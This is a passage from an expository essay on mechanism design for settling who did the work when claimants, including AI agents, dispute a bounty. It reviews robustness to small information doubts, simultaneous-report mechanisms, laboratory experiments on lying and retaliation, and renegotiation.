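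For the bounty, the payer could set both claimants a new task of the same kind. If only A can do it, B can't have done the original work. But the test only measures ability, and a copier may also be able to do the work. Two agents that run on the same model would normally both pass or both fail. Alice, the agent that took over Bob's nearly finished proof in *Agent Hunt*, was able to complete it, so the payer could not have determined whose work it was from ability alone.

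Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for such agents, but only for partial implementation. If a designer can get an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, it can also get that outcome by asking each agent for its type (its preferences, abilities and beliefs) and then recommending an action. The designer can set the rewards so that each agent does best to report honestly and follow the recommendation.

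They also show how to use what agents know about each other. With two agents, *i* and *j*, agent *i*'s reward is

*r<sub>i</sub>* = Λ(2*β<sub>i</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) − ‖*β<sub>i</sub>*‖²) − *u<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is the type that the other agent reports, and *β<sub>i</sub>* is the belief about the other agent held by the type that agent *i* reports. ‖*β<sub>i</sub>*‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities in that belief, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the payoff that an agent of the reported type would get from the outcome, and Λ is a large number. The expression in brackets is a scoring rule that an agent maximises, on average, by reporting its true belief. If every type has a different belief about the others, a large enough Λ makes honesty worth more than anything an agent could gain by lying. The designer can then get any outcome that is within the agents' abilities. This result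 doesn't depend on abilities being hard to fake, because Bergemann and colleagues let every agent claim to be any type.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited, which is more plausible for training scores than for cash. The last term cancels the agent's payoff from the outcome, so applying it to the bounty would require the payer to take the 100 back from the winner. The designer must also know which belief each type holds.

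For the bounty, the owner is certain that the other agent is a copier, and the copier is certain that the other agent is the owner. The expression in brackets is therefore 1 if exactly one agent reports being the owner, and −1 otherwise. If both tell the truth, each scores Λ. Each also scores Λ if the owner reports being the copier and the copier reports being the owner. In either case, an agent that changed its report alone would score −Λ, so both honesty and the matching pair of lies are equilibria, as they were under the naive rule that fined agents for disagreeing.

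Experiments may show which of the equilibria language models tend to choose. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Qiu and colleagues in which scoring language models against one another's answers led them to report truthfully. But a copier has more to gain from a coordinated lie than a model only answering questions.

Bergemann and colleagues leave for future work robust full implementation, which would rule out such lies without relying on fine details of what the agents believe. One of their examples does have a unique equilibrium. In it, two agents are biased in opposite directions, and the designer knows how one bias depends on the other but not the size of either. The designer can bring both agents' actions as close as it likes to the right one by tying both rewards to the difference between the two actions. Because these rewards work by revealing how the agents' preferences differ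 from case to case, they can't identify the owner when both claimants want the same thing regardless of who did the work.

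## Small doubts about what the claimants know

Complete information is a strong assumption. In a real dispute, A might think there is a small chance that its own records are wrong, or that B honestly believes it did the work. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) showed that such doubts can have large effects on staged mechanisms. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes this as the main negative result on such mechanisms.

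### A buyer, a seller and a hidden quality

Aghion and colleagues use an example from Hart and Moore. A seller has a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. Both the buyer and the seller know the quality, but a court does not. The rule to implement is that the buyer gets the good and pays what it is worth to the buyer.

This rule is not Maskin monotonic. It has the buyer pay 10 when the quality is low. When the quality is high, the buyer likes that deal better and the seller likes it just as much, but the rule no longer selects it.

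Moore and Repullo's mechanism for this case has three moves:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If it announces "high", it pays 14 for the good and the game ends.
2. If the buyer announces "low", the seller accepts or challenges. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays 10 for the good.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9. It then either buys the good for 6 or tosses a coin with the seller to decide who gets it free. If the buyer buys, the seller receives the 6 and the fine, which makes 15. If the buyer chooses the coin toss, the seller pays 9 too.

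At the last move, buying for 6 is better than a 50% chance of getting the good if the good is worth more than 12. The buyer therefore buys if quality is high, gaining 8 rather than 7, and tosses the coin if quality is low, gaining 5 rather than 4.

If the quality is high, the seller gets 15 by challenging a false "low" and 10 by accepting it, so it challenges. Lying would therefore leave the buyer with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, so it announces "high" and ends with 0. If the quality is low, a seller that challenged would end with −4, including 5 for its 50% chance of the good, so it accepts the "low" announcement and the buyer pays 10.

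### How truth-telling breaks down

Now suppose that the buyer and the seller each see a slightly unreliable signal of the quality. The table gives the probability of each pair of signals, where *ε* is a small number:

| | Both see high | Buyer high, seller low | Buyer low, seller high | Both see low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality is high** | 1 − *ε* − *ε*² | *ε* | *ε*²/2 | *ε*²/2 |
| **Quality is low** | *ε*²/2 | *ε*²/2 | *ε* | 1 − *ε* − *ε*² |

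If *ε* is 0.01, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times and the buyer's once in 10,000. Let high and low quality be equally likely, and suppose that the buyer always announces the signal it saw. The seller, expecting this, can be exploited as follows:

1. The buyer sees a high signal but announces "low".
2. The seller also saw a high signal, but it infers from the announcement that the buyer saw a low one. When the signals differ in this way, the buyer's is 200 times as likely to be right.
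3. The seller concludes that the quality is almost certainly low. It expects a challenge to end in a coin toss and leave it with −4, so it accepts.
4. The buyer pays 10 for a good worth 14.

The buyer gains 4 by lying, so always telling the truth is not an equilibrium. Making *ε* smaller doesn't help, because the buyer's signal then becomes even more reliable relative to the seller's.

Aghion and colleagues prove that allowing the players to randomise doesn't bring back the original pattern, in which the buyer nearly always tells the truth and the seller nearly always challenges a lie. If the seller nearly always challenged lies, the buyer would never lie, and the seller would then have no reason to challenge.

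The outcome can still be close to the right one. When *ε* is 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high signal lies about 3 percent of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges about 80 percent of "low" announcements. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis doesn't rule out such equilibria. But people may not find them, and Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, doubts that real players would manage the randomising.

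### A doubt that makes an empty threat credible

A different small doubt creates a much worse equilibrium. Suppose that signals are almost never wrong when the quality is high, but that each is wrong about once in 200 times when it is low. If the two signals differ, the low one is then almost certainly right. Consider these strategies:

- The buyer announces "low" whatever it saw.
- The seller never challenges.
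- If the seller did challenge, the buyer would choose the coin toss.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what the buyer would believe after an unexpected challenge. Aghion and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Every move must be a best response given the player's beliefs at that point, and beliefs after a surprise must be ones that small random mistakes could produce. So the buyer may believe that the seller saw a low signal and challenged by mistake.

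A buyer that saw a high signal would then conclude that the signals differ, in which case low quality is about 150 times as likely as high. It would therefore choose the coin toss. A seller that saw a high signal can foresee this, so it accepts 10 rather than challenge and end with about −2. The buyer pays 10 even when the good is worth 14.

With complete information, these strategies are a Nash equilibrium when the quality is high, but they are not subgame perfect. A buyer that knew the good was worth 14 would buy it for 6, so the plan to toss the coin is a credible threat only because of the doubt.

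### The general theorem

Every staged mechanism for a non-monotonic rule has this weakness. Suppose a mechanism fully implements a rule *f* in subgame perfect equilibrium under complete information, and *f* is not Maskin monotonic. Aghion and colleagues prove that there is a sequence of ever smaller doubts, each with a sequential equilibrium, such that in at least one state the equilibrium outcomes do not approach the outcome *f* prescribes.

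The proof starts from Maskin's, which shows that for some pair of states *θ* and *θ′*, the strategies that lead to *f*(*θ*) in *θ* are also a Nash equilibrium in *θ′*, where that outcome is wrong. The mechanism has no wrong subgame perfect equilibria, so the equilibrium in *θ′* must rely on an empty threat. But if there is a small doubt about the state, an agent in *θ′* who sees an unexpected move can believe that the state is *θ*, where carrying out the threat is a best response.

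The doubts in the theorem are small in the strict sense that everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is, and so on. The doubts also leave the agents' payoffs in each state unchanged, so the result doesn't rely on a few agents with strange tastes. But the theorem shows only that some small doubts cause trouble, and others may be harmless.

Chung and Ely had reached a similar conclusion in 2003 for one-round mechanisms. They studied Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, a restriction that also lets a designer implement many non-monotonic rules under complete information. Kunimoto and Tercieux extended the approach to staged mechanisms in one of the two preliminary papers behind the 2012 result. Under complete information, one agent cannot see evidence for *θ* while another sees evidence for *θ′*. They explain that a tiny change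 in information can matter so much because, once this mismatch has even a tiny probability, an agent can use it to explain a surprise.

The theorem covers mechanisms with finitely many stages in which everyone sees all earlier moves. Its main version also assumes finitely many states and messages. Aghion and colleagues extend it, under further conditions, to an infinite list of possible messages, such as the whole numbers in Moore and Repullo's general construction. They don't prove it for continuous choices, such as a bid of any real number, but they expect it to hold there under a somewhat looser notion of equilibrium.

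The proven result does not cover the mechanism that Echenique and Núñez designed for political compromise, because each side proposes a set of policies from a continuous range. This limit hardly matters for payments, because currencies have a smallest unit and a payer can cap the bids, which makes the number of possible bids finite.

### Which doubts are plausible

A bad equilibrium may depend on an odd belief. In the manuscript dispute, suppose Beth is the owner and both women are nearly sure of it. Ann names herself, and Beth must decide whether to challenge. If Ann took a challenge as a sign that she herself was the owner, she would let Beth have the manuscript rather than destroy it. Beth would then pay 200 and end with −140, so she agrees to Ann's claim and ends with 60. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief, but it is hard to see why a rival's challenge would persuade Ann that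 the manuscript was hers.

A designer might therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) requires good outcomes only in equilibria that are plausible given how people play in experiments. The main results of *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) require only that, under every small doubt, at least one equilibrium stays close to the right outcome.

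Eccles and Wegner (2016) argue in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* that people usually know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's. In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or refuses. Some workers have a better alternative than the low wage. If workers know their alternatives and the firm is slightly unsure of them, the only equilibrium is close to the one under complete information, and each worker gets the right wage. If the firm knows the workers' alternatives and the workers are slightly unsure of them, there is also an equilibrium in which the firm pays everyone the high wage, because a worker offered the low wage would suspect that they had a better alternative and refuse.

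Eccles and Wegner prove that two-stage mechanisms in which players move one at a time are robust if both players are certain of their own preferences. Longer mechanisms often are not robust. In the first buyer and seller example, truth-telling would break down even if the buyer's signal were perfect, because the seller would still trust the buyer's announcement over its own signal.

Doubt about who the owner is causes difficulty in ownership disputes because that one fact determines both claimants' preferences. A claimant who is unsure whether it is the owner is also unsure how to rank the outcomes. Two heirs who rely on conflicting family papers might have this doubt, but a bot that copies claims does not.

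### Reporting at the same time

The Simultaneous Report (SR) mechanism prevents the seller from learning anything from the buyer's announcement. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) show that mechanisms of this kind can fully implement any social choice function under complete information and are robust to small amounts of incomplete information. They also report that one such mechanism performed well in experiments. The agents' preferences must differ between the states, as in the other general results.

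Sun, one of the paper's authors, had earlier worked out a version for the same buyer and seller. Both report the quality at once. If they agree, the buyer pays 14 or 10 accordingly. If they disagree, the buyer pays the fine of 9 and chooses between buying for 6 and the coin toss. The seller gets 15 if this choice matches its own report and pays 9 if it doesn't. When the quality is high, the results are as follows, with the buyer's first:

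| | Seller reports "high" | Seller reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports "high"** | 0, 14 | −1, −9 |
| **Buyer reports "low"** | −1, 15 | 4, 10 |

The seller does better by reporting "high", no matter what the buyer reports. The buyer can work this out and prefers 0 to −1, so it reports "high" too.

This prediction needs weaker assumptions than backward induction, which assumes that players keep trusting each other's rationality whatever has happened. In Moore and Repullo's version, the seller has to trust the rationality of a buyer that has just told a lie no rational buyer should tell. If the seller lost that trust, it might not challenge the lie, and a buyer that expected no challenge would lie.

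Initial rationalizability drops that assumption. It starts with every strategy and keeps only those that, at every point of the game, are a best response to some belief about what the others will do. It then repeats the process. In each round, players must begin the game certain that the others will use strategies that have survived so far, but after an unexpected move they may believe anything. The strategies that survive every round are initially rationalizable.

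In the example, the first round removes any plan by the buyer to toss the coin when the good is worth 14. The second removes a "low" report by the seller, and the third removes a "low" report by the buyer. The buyer's last choice depends only on what the good is worth to it, not on what the buyer thinks of the seller by then.

The coin toss is a lottery that makes this last choice informative. Sun's general mechanism has a similar set of lotteries, one for each type of agent. Each type strictly prefers its own lottery, and a small doubt can't reverse a strict preference.

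A lottery could also break a copier's indifference in Gans and Holden's two-report mechanism. If B is a copier that proposes, names itself and is contradicted, it gains nothing by either giving in or persisting. Suppose that a proposer that gives in receives a 0.5 percent chance of the bounty, and its rival collects otherwise. That chance is worth 0.50 to a copier, so it now strictly prefers to give in. An owner would still refuse, because giving in would cost it about 4.48 on average. The lottery must be worth less than the fine of 1, or B would start a dispute just to enter it. With these numbers, B gives in as long as it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that it is the owner.

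Lotteries can also shrink the fines. Sun borrows a method from Abreu and Matsushima in which the agents report many times and each report decides only a small share of the outcome. If each of 100 reports controls one percent of the chance of collecting the bounty, A or B can gain little more than 1 from a single lie, so a small fine outweighs that gain.

Sun proves robustness only to doubts about other people's preferences. If the buyer can learn about its own value from the seller's report, the general theorem still applies. In the earlier case where signals are almost never wrong when the quality is high, both players might report "low" whatever they saw. The buyer would take an unexpected "high" from the seller as a mistake by someone who saw a low signal and would choose the coin toss, so a seller that reported "high" would pay 9. The seller therefore reports "low", and the buyer again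 gets a good worth 14 for 10.

### What this means for the ownership rule

Under the preferences that Gans and Holden assume, the ownership rule is Maskin monotonic, so small doubts need not undermine it. Aghion and colleagues show that any Maskin monotonic function can be implemented by a mechanism that is robust to small doubts, if the agents can make payments and value money as A and B do.

However, not every mechanism for the rule is robust. Aghion and colleagues also prove that in Moore and Repullo's general mechanism for two players with money, some small doubts prevent truth-telling whatever the rule is, because the player that moves second will copy a report it trusts instead of relying on its own signal.

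Gans and Holden's mechanisms therefore need a separate check. In the examples above, the wrong equilibria came from Nash equilibria that relied on empty threats. If a mechanism has finitely many messages and all its Nash equilibria give the right outcome, small enough doubts can't create an equilibrium with a very different outcome.

The claim window passes this test. Suppose A did the work. A does better by filing, whether or not B files. If B also filed with any positive probability, A would sometimes have to choose whether to withdraw, and its best response would be to refuse. B would then lose its fee of 2, so B does not file in any Nash equilibrium. The two-report mechanism with a fine of 1 also passes, because A does better by naming itself, whatever B does at either stage.

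The one-round version, in which the payer burns the bounty if both agents claim it, can still work when the agents have quite large doubts about who did the work. If A expects B to claim, A will still claim unless it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that B is the owner. If B expects A to claim, B will stay out unless it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that B is the owner.

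None of this applies to Solomon's claimants. Their ownership rule is not monotonic, so every mechanism the theorem covers can fail under some small doubt about what the claimants know.

### An owner who may not turn up

A more practical doubt is that the owner may not be able to object in time. Suppose B front-runs A's claim. If A's software then crashes, or the network is busy, the window may close before A's claim gets through.

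Let *q* be the probability that A misses the window, *T* the bounty and *f* the filing fee. If A misses it, B collects *T*. If A's claim arrives, A refuses to withdraw and B gets nothing. B pays the fee in both cases, so a false claim earns it, on average,

*qT* − *f*.

With a bounty of 100 and a fee of 2, copying is profitable once *q* exceeds 2 percent. If *q* is 3 percent, B gains only 1 per claim on average, but A loses far more, because the payer destroys the bounty in at least half the cases where A's claim gets through.

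The fee can therefore be arbitrarily small only if the owner is certain to appear. With a fee of one cent, copying is profitable if owners miss more than one window in 10,000. Any fixed fee works if the risk that the owner will be absent is low enough, but a smaller fee requires a lower risk.

As before, the fee must also be smaller than *L*, the owner's loss when the rival collects, so it must satisfy

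*qT* < *f* < *L*.

A loses 5 when B collects, so no fee works if *q* is 5 percent or more. The payer also needs some idea of *q* and *L*.

Different doubts can add up. Suppose that *q* is 1 percent and that an owner who is asked to withdraw does so 3 percent of the time, perhaps because it doesn't mind who collects. Neither alone would make copying profitable, but with both, B earns about 2.49 per claim, which is more than the fee.

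A longer window reduces *q*. If each block has a 30 percent chance of leaving out A's claim, independently of the other blocks, A misses a three-block window 2.7 percent of the time and a four-block window 0.8 percent of the time. The fee of 2 would be too low for the three-block window but high enough for the four-block window. Congestion often lasts for several blocks, though, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

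A deposit helps more than a higher fee. If each claimant deposits 20 and loses it when two claims arrive, B's average gain is 100*q* − 2 − 20(1 − *q*). Copying is then profitable only if A misses more than about 18 percent of windows.

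## Experiments with human participants

Even when nobody doubts the facts, a staged mechanism works only if the players respond sensibly and trust each other to do so. Experiments have found that both conditions can fail.

### Buyers who were afraid to tell the truth

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested a version of Moore and Repullo's mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Half were buyers and half were sellers, and they traded for 20 rounds, changing partners each time. In each round the buyer received a sealed container worth either 70 or 20 units to them. Ten units were worth one Australian dollar, and the students earned about 51 dollars on average.

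In ten of the rounds, both players knew what the container was worth. The rules were:

1. The buyer announces a value of 70 or 20. If the seller doesn't challenge, the buyer pays half the announced value.
2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and may then buy the container for 5 more than the announced value.
3. If the buyer accepts this offer, the seller gets the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays 25 too.

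The table gives the results when the container is worth 70 and the buyer makes the more profitable choice after a challenge, with the buyer's payoff first:

| | Seller doesn't challenge | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer announces 70** | 35, 35 | −25, −25 |
| **Buyer announces 20** | 60, 10 | 20, 50 |

The seller gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth, so a buyer who expects the seller to understand this should tell the truth.

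Sellers challenged 93 percent of lies and less than 5 percent of truthful announcements. After a challenge, buyers who had lied accepted the offer more than 90 percent of the time, and buyers who had told the truth always refused it. Yet when the container was worth 70, buyers lied 31 percent of the time, and still did so about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds. Given how often sellers challenged, buyers earned about 23 units on average by lying and about 33 by telling the truth.

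To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with another 90 students and paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do.

| | Buyers' average prediction | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a truthful announcement of 70 | 30% | 9% |
| Challenge a lie | 59% | 85% |

A buyer with these average beliefs would expect about 17 units from telling the truth and 37 from lying. Fear of an unjust challenge was enough on its own to justify lying. A buyer who lies can always end with at least 20 units, so even a buyer who is certain that the seller will challenge a lie does better by lying if they think the seller is more than 25 percent likely to challenge the truth.

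Experience did not correct these beliefs, because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth. In the longer sessions, 27 percent of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told almost two-thirds of all lies.

Buyers who told the truth were nearly as pessimistic. In 73 percent of the cases where a buyer told the truth, the buyer's stated beliefs implied that lying would have earned them more. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty rather than from the mechanism's incentives, though they caution that this calculation may be sensitive to errors in measuring beliefs. Kartik and colleagues designed a mechanism that needs only a slight preference for honesty, and if Aghion and colleagues are right, many of these buyers had one.

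In a further test with 82 students, sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. When both players knew the value, the share of buyers who lied fell to 7 percent in the second half of the sessions. This is good evidence that fear of an unjust challenge had caused most of the lies.

### Adding a small doubt

In the other ten rounds of the main experiment, each player had only a signal of the container's value, and the signal was wrong either 5 or 10 percent of the time. Buyers with a high signal announced the low value 46 percent of the time when the error rate was 5 percent and 52 percent of the time when it was 10 percent. Sellers with a low signal challenged about a fifth of low announcements, compared with 5 percent when they knew the value. In separate sessions with a 1 percent error rate, buyers lied about as often as they did when the rate was 5 percent.

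The theory of small doubts only partly explains these results. Aghion and colleagues calculate that buyers who cared only about money would still report their signals honestly in the equilibrium they consider most plausible. To predict more lying, they have to assume that buyers also enjoy punishing a seller who challenges them. Lying did not become profitable either, because sellers with a high signal still challenged at least 85 percent of low announcements.

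The buyers' beliefs changed more. The share who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42 to 25 percent, and more buyers feared being challenged when they told the truth. Ruling out challenges to high announcements helped less here than when both players knew the value. With signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time, buyers still lied in 27 percent of cases in the second half of the sessions.

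### Retaliation against a fair challenge

Moore and Repullo's general results rely on fines that can be as large as necessary. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines can provoke people to retaliate against a challenge even when it is justified.

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, describes the game. A seller first chooses how much effort to put into a good. Low effort costs the seller 30 and makes the good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort costs 120 and makes it worth 260. The buyer sees the value and announces a figure between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and the price rises with that figure.

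If the seller could not challenge, the buyer would always announce 100 and pay 70. A seller who made a high effort would lose 50, so sellers would make a low effort, even though a high effort would leave the pair 50 better off in total. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The mechanism is supposed to solve it by letting the seller challenge a low announcement. A challenge costs the buyer 250, and the buyer can then buy the good for 5 more than they announced. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 250.

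After high effort, the possible results of telling the truth or a small lie include these:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 260, seller doesn't challenge | 70 | 70 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller doesn't challenge | 85 | 55 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer accepts | −235 | 375 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |

The buyer has already lost the 250 before making the last choice. Refusing the offer would then cost the buyer another 15 and the seller 745, so revenge costs the buyer about two cents for every dollar the seller loses. In Aghion and colleagues' experiment it would have cost 60 cents, because they chose the payoffs to discourage revenge.

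The online appendix to the 2021 paper reports that buyers in the main treatment, which involved 92 students, told a small lie about a high-effort good 54 percent of the time. Sellers challenged only 26 percent of these lies, and buyers refused the offer after 94 percent of these justified challenges. Sellers made a high effort in 57 percent of rounds, although the theory predicted that they always would.

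These players predicted their partners' behavior fairly accurately. Most sellers who faced a small lie thought the buyer would probably refuse after a challenge. After high effort, 82 percent of buyers thought sellers were unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so, and sellers challenged it 18 percent of the time.

Random mistakes can't explain a refusal rate of 94 percent. If people chose with some randomness but made mistakes less often when they stood to lose more money, they would refuse no more than half the time. Fehr and colleagues surveyed the students two weeks before the experiment about how readily they punish unkind acts. A buyer who intends to retaliate has less reason to fear a challenge, and buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort.

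Sellers may be vengeful too, but revenge was much more expensive for them. A seller who expected the buyer to refuse would lose 425 by challenging an announcement of 240, while the buyer would lose 335. Revenge would therefore cost the seller $1.27 for every dollar the buyer lost.

In the last ten rounds, either player could opt out of the mechanism before the seller chose an effort level. Buyers opted out 58 percent of the time and sellers 16 percent.

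### Attempts to repair the mechanism

Fehr and colleagues tried several changes. In one treatment they lowered every price by 20 to make honesty more rewarding for buyers. In another they kept those lower prices and cut the fine to 80. In a third they restored the original prices and fine but gave students extra training, which explained their partner's incentives and included six rounds against a computer that maximised its own earnings. The first three columns of results below cover rounds with high effort:

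| | Buyer tells a small lie | Seller challenges it | Buyer then refuses | Buyer opts out in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original version** | 54% | 26% | 94% | 58% |
| **Lower prices** | 15% | 67% | 80% | 65% |
| **Lower prices and a fine of 80** | 10% | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| **Extra training** | 19% | 72% | 55% | 57% |

All three changes reduced small lies, but none made buyers more willing to use the mechanism. With lower prices, 38 percent of buyers announced more than the good was worth after high effort. Many seem to have overpaid to avoid an unjust challenge. When Fehr and colleagues ruled out challenges to truthful announcements, such overpayment almost disappeared after high effort. But buyers still retaliated against justified challenges to small lies, refusing 87 percent of the time.

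With the smaller fine, 41 percent of buyers announced the lowest possible value, 100, after high effort. They expected a challenge and nearly always accepted the offer that followed, which left them with 75. Telling the truth would have given them 90 without a challenge but −80 with one. A buyer who thought an unjust challenge was more than about 9 percent likely would therefore do better on average by announcing 100. Almost all of these lies came from students who had turned down a gamble with equal chances of winning 12 dollars and losing 10, so dislike of risk probably contributed.

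Extra training seems to have reduced retaliation in Fehr and colleagues' experiment, although they conclude that it did not. Refusals after challenges to small lies fell from 94 to 55 percent, and some of the original refusals may have been misunderstandings. Even so, each pair earned 54.5 on average, less than the 90 it could have earned by choosing low effort without the mechanism.

Their final redesign used retaliation to encourage sellers to challenge lies. Both players report the value at the same time. If the reports differ, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. Because the seller has already paid, it loses less than before if the buyer rebuffs the challenge. With fines of 250, a seller facing an announcement of 240 would need to be willing to give up only 52 cents for every dollar the buyer lost, instead of $1.27.

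In the first ten rounds with this mechanism, buyers told the truth about three-quarters of the time after high effort. When a buyer understated the value and the seller's report differed, the seller challenged in 44 of 47 cases, and the buyer accepted the offer in 33 of those. But the reports also differed in 64 cases where the buyer had not understated the value, and 31 of those ended without a trade. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the redesign achieves high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. They also show that it can have an equilibrium in which both players report the same lie, even where the original mechanism would have led them to report truthfully.

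### The SR mechanism against its rivals

In the SR mechanism, conflicting reports automatically trigger the challenge stage, so nobody has to decide to challenge, which sellers avoided doing in Fehr and colleagues' main treatment.

Chen and colleagues found that an SR mechanism led people to tell the truth both when they knew the state and when they were slightly unsure of it. It produced more truth-telling and more efficient outcomes than various earlier mechanisms. They also tried it on a hold-up problem in which both parties invest before they trade, so each may invest too little for fear that the other will take the gains. The mechanism led to efficient investment. People were also willing to use it when they had a choice, unlike most buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiments.

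This is the most encouraging laboratory evidence for staged mechanisms, and it is relevant to Gans and Holden's two-report version. But both sides in a hold-up problem can gain from a mechanism that works, whereas a copier gains nothing from one that reliably identifies the owner. In Gans and Holden's version, the copier is also indifferent between its options at the last stage unless the payer adds a lottery.

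### From trades to ownership disputes

In 2003, Ponti, Gantner, López-Pintado and Montgomery studied two mechanisms for Solomon's dilemma. According to Aghion and colleagues, Ponti and coauthors were concerned that the claimant who moves first may act against its own interest if it fears that the second will behave irrationally.

The harm this fear does depends on how much an honest claimant stands to lose. In the manuscript dispute, Ann can claim her own manuscript and end with 100, or give it up and end with 60. If she claimed it and Beth foolishly challenged her, Ann would end with −140. She would do better to give up the manuscript if she thought the chance of a challenge was more than one in six. Buyers in Aghion and colleagues' longer sessions put the chance of an unjust challenge at 30 percent on average. In Glazer and Ma's game for the painting, an owner that moves first risks only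 the fine of 1 to gain 100, so it should claim the painting unless it is about 99 percent sure that the rival will claim too.

Gans and Holden's two-report mechanism protects the owner from this problem, because A does better to name itself no matter what it expects B to do. But B has to believe that A will not give in. In Aghion and colleagues' main experiment, sellers who knew the value let about 7 percent of lies pass. If owners gave in that often, the fine would have to be about 7 to make copying unprofitable, which is more than the 5 that A loses when B collects. Buyers in the longer sessions expected about 41 percent of their lies to succeed. The fine would have to be about 70 to deter a copier with that belief.

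The claim window with a deposit of 20 is more robust. Under the contract, the owner is asked to withdraw only half the time, so even a copier that expects the owner to give in 41 percent of the time would lose about 1 on average by filing.

Retaliation could both help and hurt an owner. A person who has done the work may refuse to let a copier collect, even at a cost, which makes the threat of forfeiture more credible. But a human copier may also refuse to let the owner collect. Buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiment gave up 15 to punish a seller who was in the right, whereas a copier in the claim window can destroy the owner's bounty at no further cost to itself.

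### Which failures might machines avoid?

Mistakes in reasoning are the problem most likely to become rarer when the claimants are AI agents. Sefton and Yavas found in 1996 that people did worse in versions of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism with 8 and 12 stages than in a 4-stage version whose incentives were too weak in theory. Later work by Katok, Sefton and Yavas suggested that people reason only a few steps ahead. This counts against Sun's proposal to shrink fines by collecting many reports, at least when the claimants are people. A program that could work through all the steps might not have this problem.

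Better reasoning alone would not remove false beliefs about a partner. A flawless reasoner should still lie in Aghion and colleagues' game if it thinks that sellers often challenge truthful reports. Machines might be able to learn more about each other, for example by examining a partner's past behaviour. But an agent that learns only from the results of its own choices could keep its false beliefs, like the buyers who always lied.

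AI agents could differ from people most in their motives beyond money, and the differences would not always help. An agent that cared only about its balance would accept the offer that saved it 15, so sellers could safely challenge small lies. But it would also lack the preference for honesty that seems to have kept many buyers truthful, and the resentment that makes an owner refuse to let a copier collect. Experiments on learned agents are needed to find out whether they have picked up any of these motives from people.

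## Maskin and Moore: what happens if the claimants can renegotiate

A copier that can destroy the owner's bounty at no further cost can also charge the owner for sparing it. Forfeiture wastes 100, so both claimants gain if they avoid it and share the money. In economics, renegotiation means bargaining to replace the outcome a mechanism prescribes. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, worked out which rules a designer can still implement when the agents can renegotiate.

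### What the agents really end up with

Maskin and Moore leave out the details of the bargaining and summarise it in a renegotiation function, written here as *r*(*a*, *θ*). It gives the outcome that the agents really end up with when the mechanism prescribes *a* and the state is *θ*. They make three assumptions about it:

- The agents all know the function, so they can predict how any bargain will end.
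- Bargaining is efficient, meaning that it never stops at an outcome that the agents could improve on for one of them without hurting another.
- No agent ends up worse off than under *a*, because it could insist on *a*.

The designer doesn't choose this function, which depends on the agents' bargaining strength. One agent may be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keep the whole gain. Another common assumption is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome *b* that maximises the product of the agents' gains, *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b*, *θ*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *θ*). Under this solution, agents split the gain equally if they care only about the average amount of money they receive and can pay each other.

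In Maskin and Moore's smallest example, one agent chooses between outcomes *a* and *b*. The right outcome is *a* in state *θ* and *b* in state *θ′*, and the agent prefers the right one in each state, so the designer can let it choose. But in *θ* both agents prefer a third outcome, *c*, to *b*, and the agent that chooses likes *c* best. If the agents would replace *b* with *c* in *θ*, that agent chooses *b* in *θ* too, in order to get *c*. The mechanism would still work if they replaced *b* with *a* instead. The designer therefore has to know both whether the agents can renegotiate and what they would agree to.

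### The earlier conditions after bargaining

Most of the earlier theory still holds if we replace each prescribed outcome with its renegotiated version. For one-round mechanisms, Maskin monotonicity becomes renegotiation-monotonicity. For each state *θ*, the designer must be able to prescribe some *a* that the agents turn into the right outcome, so that *r*(*a*, *θ*) = *f*(*θ*). If the same *a* would lead to a wrong outcome in another state *θ′*, there must be an agent *i* and a prescribed outcome *b* such that

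*u<sub>i</sub>*(*r*(*a*, *θ*), *θ*) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*r*(*b*, *θ*), *θ*)  and  *u<sub>i</sub>*(*r*(*b*, *θ′*), *θ′*) > *u<sub>i</sub>*(*r*(*a*, *θ′*), *θ′*).

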